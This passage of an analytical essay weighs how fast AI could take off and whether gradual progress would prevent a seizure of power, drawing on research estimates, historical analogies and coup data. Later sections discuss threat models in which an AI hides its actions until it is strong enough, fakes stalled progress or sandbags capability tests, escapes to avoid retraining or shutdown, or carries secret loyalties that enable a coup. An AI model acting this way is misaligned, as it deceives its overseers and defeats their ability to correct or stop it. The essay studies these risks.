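In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of further splits each split causes. Here is what happens if 1,000 nuclei split in the first generation.

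| k | Splits 100 generations later | Splits 1,000 generations later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | About 21 million |

A reactor with a k of 0.99 looks much like one with a k of 1.01, but the reaction dies out when k is just below 1 and keeps growing until something stops it when k is just above 1. Fermi's team was careful to go only slightly over 1. According to Yudkowsky, their k reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

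For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If one unit lets an AI find another 0.9 units, these let it find 0.81, and so on, the total approaches ten units and progress then stops without outside help. If k is 1.1, progress continues. So two almost identical AI systems could differ in whether they can start an intelligence explosion.

The comparison also suggests how people might get some warning. One unit of improvement leads to a total of two when k is 0.5, ten when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. If k rises slowly, anyone measuring how much AI contributes to its own progress should see that contribution become very large before k reaches 1.

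Gradualists can also ask why this loop would be special. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. For decades, for example, computers have helped engineers design better computers without causing an explosion. But engineers were still doing most of the design work, which could change.

### Does each doubling take less time?

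A reactor's k can stay constant, but research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, while better AI makes the researchers more productive. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI's capability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The lengths form a geometric series:

12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

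Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so something must slow the process before then. The table compares this case with doublings that always take 12 months (a ratio of 1) and doublings that each take 20% longer than the one before (a ratio of 1.2).

| Doublings completed | Capability | Months taken at a ratio of 0.7 | At a ratio of 1 | At a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
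| 2 | 4 times | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 times | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 39 | 120 | 312 |

None of the three paths contains a jump. They are indistinguishable for the first year. The second doubling comes only six months earlier on the fastest path than on the slowest, but the tenth comes almost 23 years earlier. The fastest path is also very sensitive to its ratio. With a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the series would converge at 120 months instead of 40.

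Economists and AI forecasters estimate this ratio from the returns to research effort. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. One more doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much total research. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

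2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson built this feedback into a larger model for Open Philanthropy that also includes spending on AI and better chips. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, a gap that developers cross faster as AI takes over more of the research. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years, with about a one in four chance that it would take less than one year.

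Davidson later worked at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, on the narrower question of whether AI software could improve explosively even if nobody made any more chips. He and Daniel Eth concluded in 2025 that r was probably above 1, so it could. In a second paper that year, he and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

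With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, an infinite series of doublings would take just over nine years. AI that had fully automated research might start much faster, and if its first doubling took two months, the whole series would take about 18 months. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, so progress in their model eventually slows down.

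These estimates are very uncertain because few data sets measure both research effort and software progress. In the range Davidson and Houlden use, each doubling takes anywhere from 39% less time than the previous one to nearly three times as long.

### Scarce chips, slow experiments and harder ideas

AI researchers have to run experiments, and these need computing power. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, infinitely fast programmers could only halve the time it takes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the similar point that as AI takes over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress. The report adds that computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

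The company's own chips were in demand. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power for the affected experiments fell by 59% within a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85% of the fall.

How much a shortage of chips would limit an intelligence explosion depends on whether labour can replace computing power. More capable AI could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and make fewer mistakes that waste a large one. If such improvements always help a little, the shortage would slow an explosion, but if every important discovery needs a certain number of large experiments, the shortage would cap it.

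Slow experiments set a different limit, because a new model takes time to train no matter how well it is designed. Suppose each doubling in the series above must take at least two months. The first six doublings still finish in 35 months, and then the pace stops increasing. The series no longer converges, but capability continues to grow 64-fold every year.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling at its usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But research effort doubled only about four times over that period, while chip density doubled more than 20 times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5. Even with ideas getting harder to find, returns that high would have made progress accelerate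 if better chips could have done all the research on better chips. They couldn't, so chip density grew only exponentially.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that each doubling may add little intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in things like chess and weather forecasting, so a thousandfold improvement in software might make an AI only modestly more intelligent. Models that count doublings of efficiency don't settle this. But a fixed gain per doubling still adds up quickly if the doublings keep getting shorter. If each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the last five of ten doublings take less than six months in total.

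### How much faster is AI research going?

Until recently, nobody had good evidence on whether any of these limits were binding. That began to change in November 2026 with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

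| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know how well they carry over to other work. The speed-up may also look larger than it is because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The METR team was also not unanimous.

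METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, it credited human research for the gains it could identify. According to Brinsa, one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, while another told METR that AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff reported early signs of such contributions.

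Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors go faster. If so, that suggests the details are important, but outsiders still can't tell whether they support or weaken the case that AI is an exception.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this could be true even if models are improving only twice as fast. AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of that progress, and the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

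Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace at which methods improve therefore takes nine times as much labour. Ideas have also become harder to find, so Cotra estimates that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

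Her calculation makes current AI look more powerful, but it also suggests that further acceleration would take more labour. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the fact that new ideas get harder to find, going four times as fast as before would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times as much labour. Copies of an AI might supply that labour quickly if they could do the whole job. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

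Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues disagreed.

OpenAI found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. In September, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

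The company's follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. If progress depends on the slowest part of the work, the low success rate on these coding tasks matters more than the high rate on monitoring.

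### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year, automated research could plausibly explain a large part of the speed-up, and the acceleration seems likely to increase if the trend continues. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

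In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

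A benchmark would have shown the factor passing two only after the research behind the tested models was finished, so it was sensible for Anthropic to take expectations into account. But Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it expects a factor slightly above two or a much higher one.

The difference matters because a single doubling in speed doesn't make an explosion. Anthropic's progress could stay at the new pace, with each doubling taking as long as the last. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

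So far this is the kind of change in growth rate that has often followed new methods, not a discontinuity. It still surprised good forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Shorter and longer forecasts

Christiano now thinks an explosion could come very soon. If nobody slows down, he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He can believe this and still be a gradualist, because growth can accelerate without a jump if each doubling takes less time than the last.

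The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more abruptly. Earlier this year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most, and possibly in months. He expects this to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's recent success in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, and what that success implied for AI research.

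That inference is the weakest part of his case. A computer can check a proof or test whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but it can't easily check whether an idea is worth a month of scarce computing power. One reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he wasn't seeing anything like the progress the essay described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel rejected the idea that GPT-6 could already automate all office work, and agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. His forecast therefore requires researchers, human or AI, to fix this weakness within a few years.

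Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In 2025 he and Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For next year, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence. Both think the danger is serious enough to need a plan now.

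## Does gradual progress prevent a sudden seizure of power?

Fast progress in AI need not put one group far ahead of everyone else. If several companies and countries improve their AI in small steps, the leader will face rivals with only slightly worse systems, and those rivals can join forces. On this view, nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. Gradualists also expect warnings, because weaker AIs or less well-equipped people should try to seize power and fail before anyone can succeed.

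Christiano extends his argument about profits to seizures of power. He argues that if an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, somebody could have spent less money a little earlier on an AI that gave a large military advantage, then used it to take the later project's resources. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett applies the same idea to AI systems that turn against their developers. He argues that if no new system is more powerful than all the earlier ones combined, developers can use the earlier ones to monitor each new system and can shut it down if it misbehaves. He expects a failure to look more like a flawed software release, such as Windows Vista, than like world domination.

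In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that this assumes everybody can safely use the most powerful AI they can build. Developers who don't trust their own system will hold it back, but an AI that has escaped human control has no such reason to hold back. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, adds that defence may be harder than attack. To protect nuclear weapons from hackers, for example, a military might have to let an AI into the computers that control them, which it probably wouldn't do. People would also need to prepare for many kinds of attack. If there were five, and each defence independently had a 90% chance of being ready in time, the chance of all five being ready would be only 59%.

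### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. In general, the leader's advantage is

2^(length of lead ÷ doubling time)

so a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up.

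| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed for an advantage of 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world, though he added that it might not try.

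His evidence came from military history. Several times in the past 300 years, he thought, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. New types of warship kept making older ones obsolete, until a single new ship could defeat an entire old fleet. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the combined world of 1910. These comparisons are rough, since an army of 1939 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts in 1910. If a 30-year lead was once enough, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster, and technology companies often have leads that long.

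In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose a company knows 60 useful things that its rival doesn't, and the rival learns 10 a month. The rival is six months behind. If AI then helps the rival learn 100 a month, the rival can reach the leader's present position in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need to know 600 things that the rival doesn't.

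Kokotajlo compares the two companies to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of the companies if each keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90% of their progress comes from discoveries that everyone shares, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much shorter. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible.

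The value of a lead depends on how much the leader can keep secret. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and failed. Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can, especially if investors support it for years without demanding that it sell anything. Leaks and spying also may not speed up as much as research does. If stealing a rival's methods always takes six months, the rival will be 1.4 times as capable as the thief when capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable when it doubles monthly.

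The leading companies are close together on public measures. In September, OpenAI's best model was less than two months of progress ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch's index. Their unreleased models could be further apart. A company that uses its best AI only for its own research gives rivals less to learn from, so the gap may widen.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he didn't think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company.

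### The bomb and the conquistadors

The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. The bomb was a huge technical leap, but the United States didn't dominate the world with it during those years. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia that same year and won the Chinese civil war in 1949.

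One reason is that the Americans had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. Bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences, and soldiers would then have had to occupy the country. American leaders also didn't want another enormous war, though some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening one to make the Soviet Union accept international control. We can't tell how much the outcome depended on what the United States could do and how much on what it was willing to do. A more ruthless government might have tried to use the monopoly, particularly if it had lasted until the Americans had hundreds of bombs.

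The length of the American nuclear monopoly also gives Kokotajlo some support. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years after the first American bomb to build its own. If a rival in AI took four years to copy a breakthrough while progress was ten times faster, the leader would gain the equivalent of 40 years of progress at the old pace.

The Spanish conquest of the Americas shows how much a small force can do. Hernán Cortés, who brought down the Aztec empire, landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took 168 men into the Inca town of Cajamarca and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, despite his army of tens of thousands nearby. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but their weapons had improved gradually and were nowhere near enough to defeat an empire alone. After smallpox had killed much of the population, Cortés besieged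 the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war, and he could give orders through Atahualpa because Inca officials were used to obeying one man.

The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro are closer to what Kokotajlo fears from a company or an AI than a war between great powers would be. A small group can take over a large organisation by exploiting its divisions or capturing its leadership, without being stronger than the whole. However, we remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. In 1528 another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, marched inland in Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. The two successes show that such a takeover is possible, but they are very weak evidence of how often attempts work.

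Atahualpa knew the Spaniards were coming and had sent an envoy to inspect them, but he let them cross the mountains because they seemed too few to be dangerous.

### When is it worth trying?

A gradual increase in ability can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. A general might value keeping her job at 60 points, ruling the country at 100, and a failed coup at 0. A coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 60%. If that chance rises by two percentage points a year, from 50% to 70% over a decade, she has no reason to act for the first five years, and anyone judging her by her record would think she was loyal. After that, she has reason to attempt a coup, though she may wait even longer if she expects her chances to keep improving.

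Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning in his example of an AI that waits while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing. He adds that the early signs would be easy to misread, because a weaker AI might learn to avoid actions that its operators would notice and dislike, and they would probably be pleased with its good behaviour. He expects that if they did recognise the danger and stop, somebody else would carry on.

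Kulveit is more hopeful in *Continuity Assumptions*. He imagines developers who test a model throughout training on "tripwires", tasks that reveal whether it can deceive people. If ability grows continuously, the model won't go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one training step. At some point it will have deceptive tendencies but be bad at acting on them. Developers could then slow down or stop, study a real example of a deceptive model, test their remedies on it, and show it to people who had doubted the danger.

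The two views differ over whether an AI starts to want to deceive people before or after it understands that it would get caught. It will make clumsy attempts only if it tries too early. Kulveit's tests partly avoid this problem, because they measure what a model can do instead of waiting for it to choose to do it. But a model that understands the tests might do badly on purpose. One commenter on the essay suggested that an AI could pretend to have stopped improving at about human level until it was much stronger.

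An AI may also have good reasons not to wait. If the general expects to lose her job next month, keeping quiet might be worth 5 points instead of 60, and even a 10% chance of success becomes worth taking. AI companies often replace or retrain their models. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that the first AIs with goals of their own will be too weak to take over the world, and that people will be able to modify them or shut them down at any time. Such AIs would have reason to seek some form of autonomy early, for instance by trying to escape. People would then probably see failed attempts before a successful one.

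*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that many of the standard arguments for expecting AI takeover assume that an AI could take over very easily, in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, the AI's decision whether to try depends much more on what it can get by other means. Treating AIs better could therefore make an attempt less likely, although it would also remove one reason for weak AIs to reveal themselves.

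### How much time would a warning give?

A commenter challenged Kulveit with an extreme case in which somebody invents a new training method and a single AI goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. This change would be continuous, but it seems no safer than a jump. Kulveit answered that developers control the length of training, so an automatic monitoring system could still stop it near the human level. Developers might have such a system because an earlier, smaller disaster had frightened them. The commenter expected this stage to last a year or two rather than 24 hours, but thought that was still too short to solve hard safety problems and that competition would prevent a pause.

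Yudkowsky doubts that people respond to warnings in proportion to their size. He argues that a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001 need not follow a smaller one, such as somebody flying a small plane into a building and killing 100 people. He wouldn't be surprised if there had been such a precursor, but says that the world must then have reacted very differently to the two events. The 1993 terrorist bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people, was a precursor of a kind, and the United States responded to it with arrests and trials rather than invasions.

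Institutions also don't speed up just because technology does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century of technological and political change happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Manhattan Project produces a bomb in about three months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people still thought at their usual speed, it would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions of 1962, later wrote that a choice made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

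If progress runs at ten times the usual pace, a warning that would have come a year before a disaster comes about five weeks before it. Gradual progress still gives some warning, but that helps only if people have already decided what they will do.

### What coups can tell us

Coups are the most common way for a small group to suddenly take control of a country. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of the government. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup therefore counts as a failure, because the officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev held power for only three days.

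With around 150 countries in an average year, this gives a base rate of about 5% per country per year for coup attempts and 2.5% for successful coups. The risk varies widely by region. Africa had 169 attempts, while Europe had 12, of which four succeeded. Attempts have become less frequent since the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. Attempts have continued since then, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added one in Niger on 29 August 2026.

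The success rate probably overstates a typical group of plotters' chances. Like the general, most plotters presumably wait until they expect to win, and many never act. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. About 54% of the attempts succeeded, or 41% if we also count the conspiracies. Including undiscovered plots would lower the figure further.

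If AI takeovers succeeded as often as coups, the first open attempt would have roughly an even chance of success, so we couldn't count on seeing failed attempts first. Weak AIs might fail more often, but only if they tried before they were ready. A gradualist who expects several failed attempts needs to explain why AIs or their owners would be less patient than coup plotters.

Coups also depend on other people. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) shows with data from 1950 to 2020 that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few. A civilian who wants to seize power usually has to persuade soldiers to help, and a general has to persuade other soldiers not to interfere. Each person they approach might refuse or report them.

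### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person seize power without anybody else's support. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because most soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots and drones that obeyed one person replaced those soldiers, this safeguard would be gone. The whole army wouldn't have to be automated, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

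Forethought describes two other dangers. Someone at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to one person, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay could mean an enormous gap in ability if progress accelerated.

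Slow diffusion offers some protection. A loyal or secretly loyal AI army can't seize power until a government has bought and deployed it, which takes years and is hard to hide. In April 2025 Forethought also judged that researchers could train AI systems to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover. That fits Kulveit's expectation that weak deception will come first, though in this case researchers produced it on purpose. But war or the fear of war could lead governments to rush the deployment of AI armies, and a leader with sole access to superhuman strategic advice might be able to seize power without one.

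Such a leader might already be in office. Forethought worries about presidents who use AI to watch opponents, enforce laws selectively and replace officials who would have refused an illegal order. Powell and Thyne exclude sitting leaders who extend their own power, and they removed 52 such cases from their list of possible coups. So even a very low rate of ordinary coups in rich democracies would be little evidence that this danger is small.

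Forethought's evidence is mostly arguments and invented scenarios about AI that outperforms the best human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power. It identifies why coups are rare in democracies, which is that they need many people to cooperate, but it doesn't show that AI-enabled coups are likely. A forecaster can keep using the low base rate for democracies while people still make up the army and the civil service, but should trust it less as AI replaces them.

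Many of Forethought's proposed safeguards would keep power divided. They include buying military AI from several companies, ensuring that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup, letting outside experts check models for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems with several independent groups. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people who would seize power if it were easy wouldn't work hard to create the opportunity.

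In the gradualist argument, slightly weaker rivals keep the leader in check. A government could remove the domestic rivals by merging its country's AI companies into one secret project, and it might have good security reasons for doing so. This could happen without a sudden jump in technology.

### Losing control without a seizure

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit warned in 2022 that even if developers made each AI do what its owner wanted, humans might end up powerless and with no idea what was going on. He developed the idea with Raymond Douglas and other researchers in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

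"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it can't ignore them entirely, and a company needs staff and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies need people less, even if no AI is plotting to take power. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, because a company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to use AI may fall behind its neighbours. The changes can also reinforce each other, for example if AI companies use their growing wealth to influence the laws that are supposed to restrain them.

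States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent. Forethought notes that governments which don't depend on taxing their citizens often become less accountable to them, and that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to run hospitals, staff ministries and serve in the army, so it has faced only part of the problem.

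A gradualist can answer that a slow loss of influence gives people time to notice and vote for something else, which is a reasonable hope, particularly where elections work well. But voters may see little reason to object if they are getting richer, and by the time they do object, they may be less able to make anyone listen. This argument is still speculative, since AI has not yet replaced enough workers, officials or soldiers to test it.

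Continuity doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because the loss can happen without a break in any trend. Suppose people do all of a country's work today, and AI takes over another 4% of the total each year. At first a general strike would stop the whole economy. After ten years a strike would stop 60% of it, and after 25 years it would stop none of it.

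## How much weight should the prior carry in a forecast?

Anyone who plans for AI has to turn "jumps are rare" into a number. The surveys of past technologies give yearly rates. If the chance of a jump is p each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − p)^10

| Yearly chance of a jump | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% |

The first row shows the rate of large jumps that AI Impacts and Sempere each found. Smaller jumps are more common. If we count every jump AI Impacts found that was worth more than ten years of progress, not just the large, robust ones, the rate rises about sixfold, to roughly 6% over ten years. In AI, even a jump worth two years of progress could matter a great deal, but nobody has counted jumps that small.

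### From a typical technology to AI

Sempere gave a typical technology about a 10% chance of being the kind that has large jumps, and technologies of that kind a 1% chance of a jump each year. For AI, Sempere raised these figures to 30% and 2%. This raises the chance of a large jump within ten years from about 1% (10% of 10%) to 5.5% (30% of 18%).

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the move from 10% to 30% needs. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and a 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. Dividing the second by the first gives

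(3 ÷ 7) ÷ (1 ÷ 9) ≈ 3.9

so the evidence has to be about 3.9 times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. The only specific evidence Sempere offered was that GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. Sempere admitted that the adjustment wasn't principled and that more thought might change it substantially.

GPT-3 is closer to an example of continuity than of discontinuity. It had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model, which Microsoft had introduced four months before, but as a commenter pointed out, OpenAI built it to see whether its scaling laws would keep holding, and they did.

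Evidence is this strong only if it is rare among technologies that improve smoothly. Heavy investment and excited experts don't qualify, because many technologies that never jump have them too. A feedback loop or threshold that most technologies lack is a better candidate. Two independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were twice as likely if AI will jump as if it won't. The arguments from human evolution and from self-improvement overlap, since both depend on small changes to a mind having huge effects, so a forecaster who multiplies them counts some of the evidence twice. AI is also a crowded and profitable field, which makes a jump less likely. If that halves the odds, the other evidence has to favor a jump by nearly eight to one. Sempere's 30% is a reasonable guess.

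### A jump in any important ability

Another participant in the same discussion argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. GPT-3 might have stayed on trend at predicting text but jumped above trend at reasoning or writing code.

Suppose there are ten such abilities, including hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and each has a 10% chance of jumping in a given period. If they are independent, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Even at the base rate of 1% per decade for each, the chance is almost 10% per decade.

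The abilities are not independent, because the same models have all of them. The next table assumes that part of each ability's 10% chance of a jump comes from a shared breakthrough that would make all ten jump together.

| Part of the 10% that comes from a shared breakthrough | Chance that at least one ability jumps | Chance that all ten jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half | 45% | 5% |
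| Nine-tenths | 19% | 9% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A forecaster who lowers the 65% chance of a surprise to account for correlation should also worry more about the worst surprise, a jump in everything at once, because correlation makes that far more likely.

### Which past cases count?

A base rate also depends on the reference class. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If S of N past cases jumped, the chance that the next one will is

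(S + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

as if one had already seen one extra case that jumped and one that didn't. Here is what the rule gives for four classes that might include AI.

| Reference class | Past jumps | Chance that the next case jumps |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | About 4 of Sempere's 50 | 10% |
| Software | 0 of 2 (chess and image recognition) | 25% |
| General-purpose technologies, judged by economic output | 0 of 3 (steam, electricity and computing) | 20% |
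| New kinds of mind | 1 of 1 (humans) | 67% |

The last three figures mostly come from the two imaginary cases. If Go counts as a jump in software, the 25% rises to 40%. If human evolution was too slow to count as a jump, the 67% falls to 33%. The classes that most closely resemble AI contain the fewest cases, so they provide the weakest grounds for correcting anyone's opinion.

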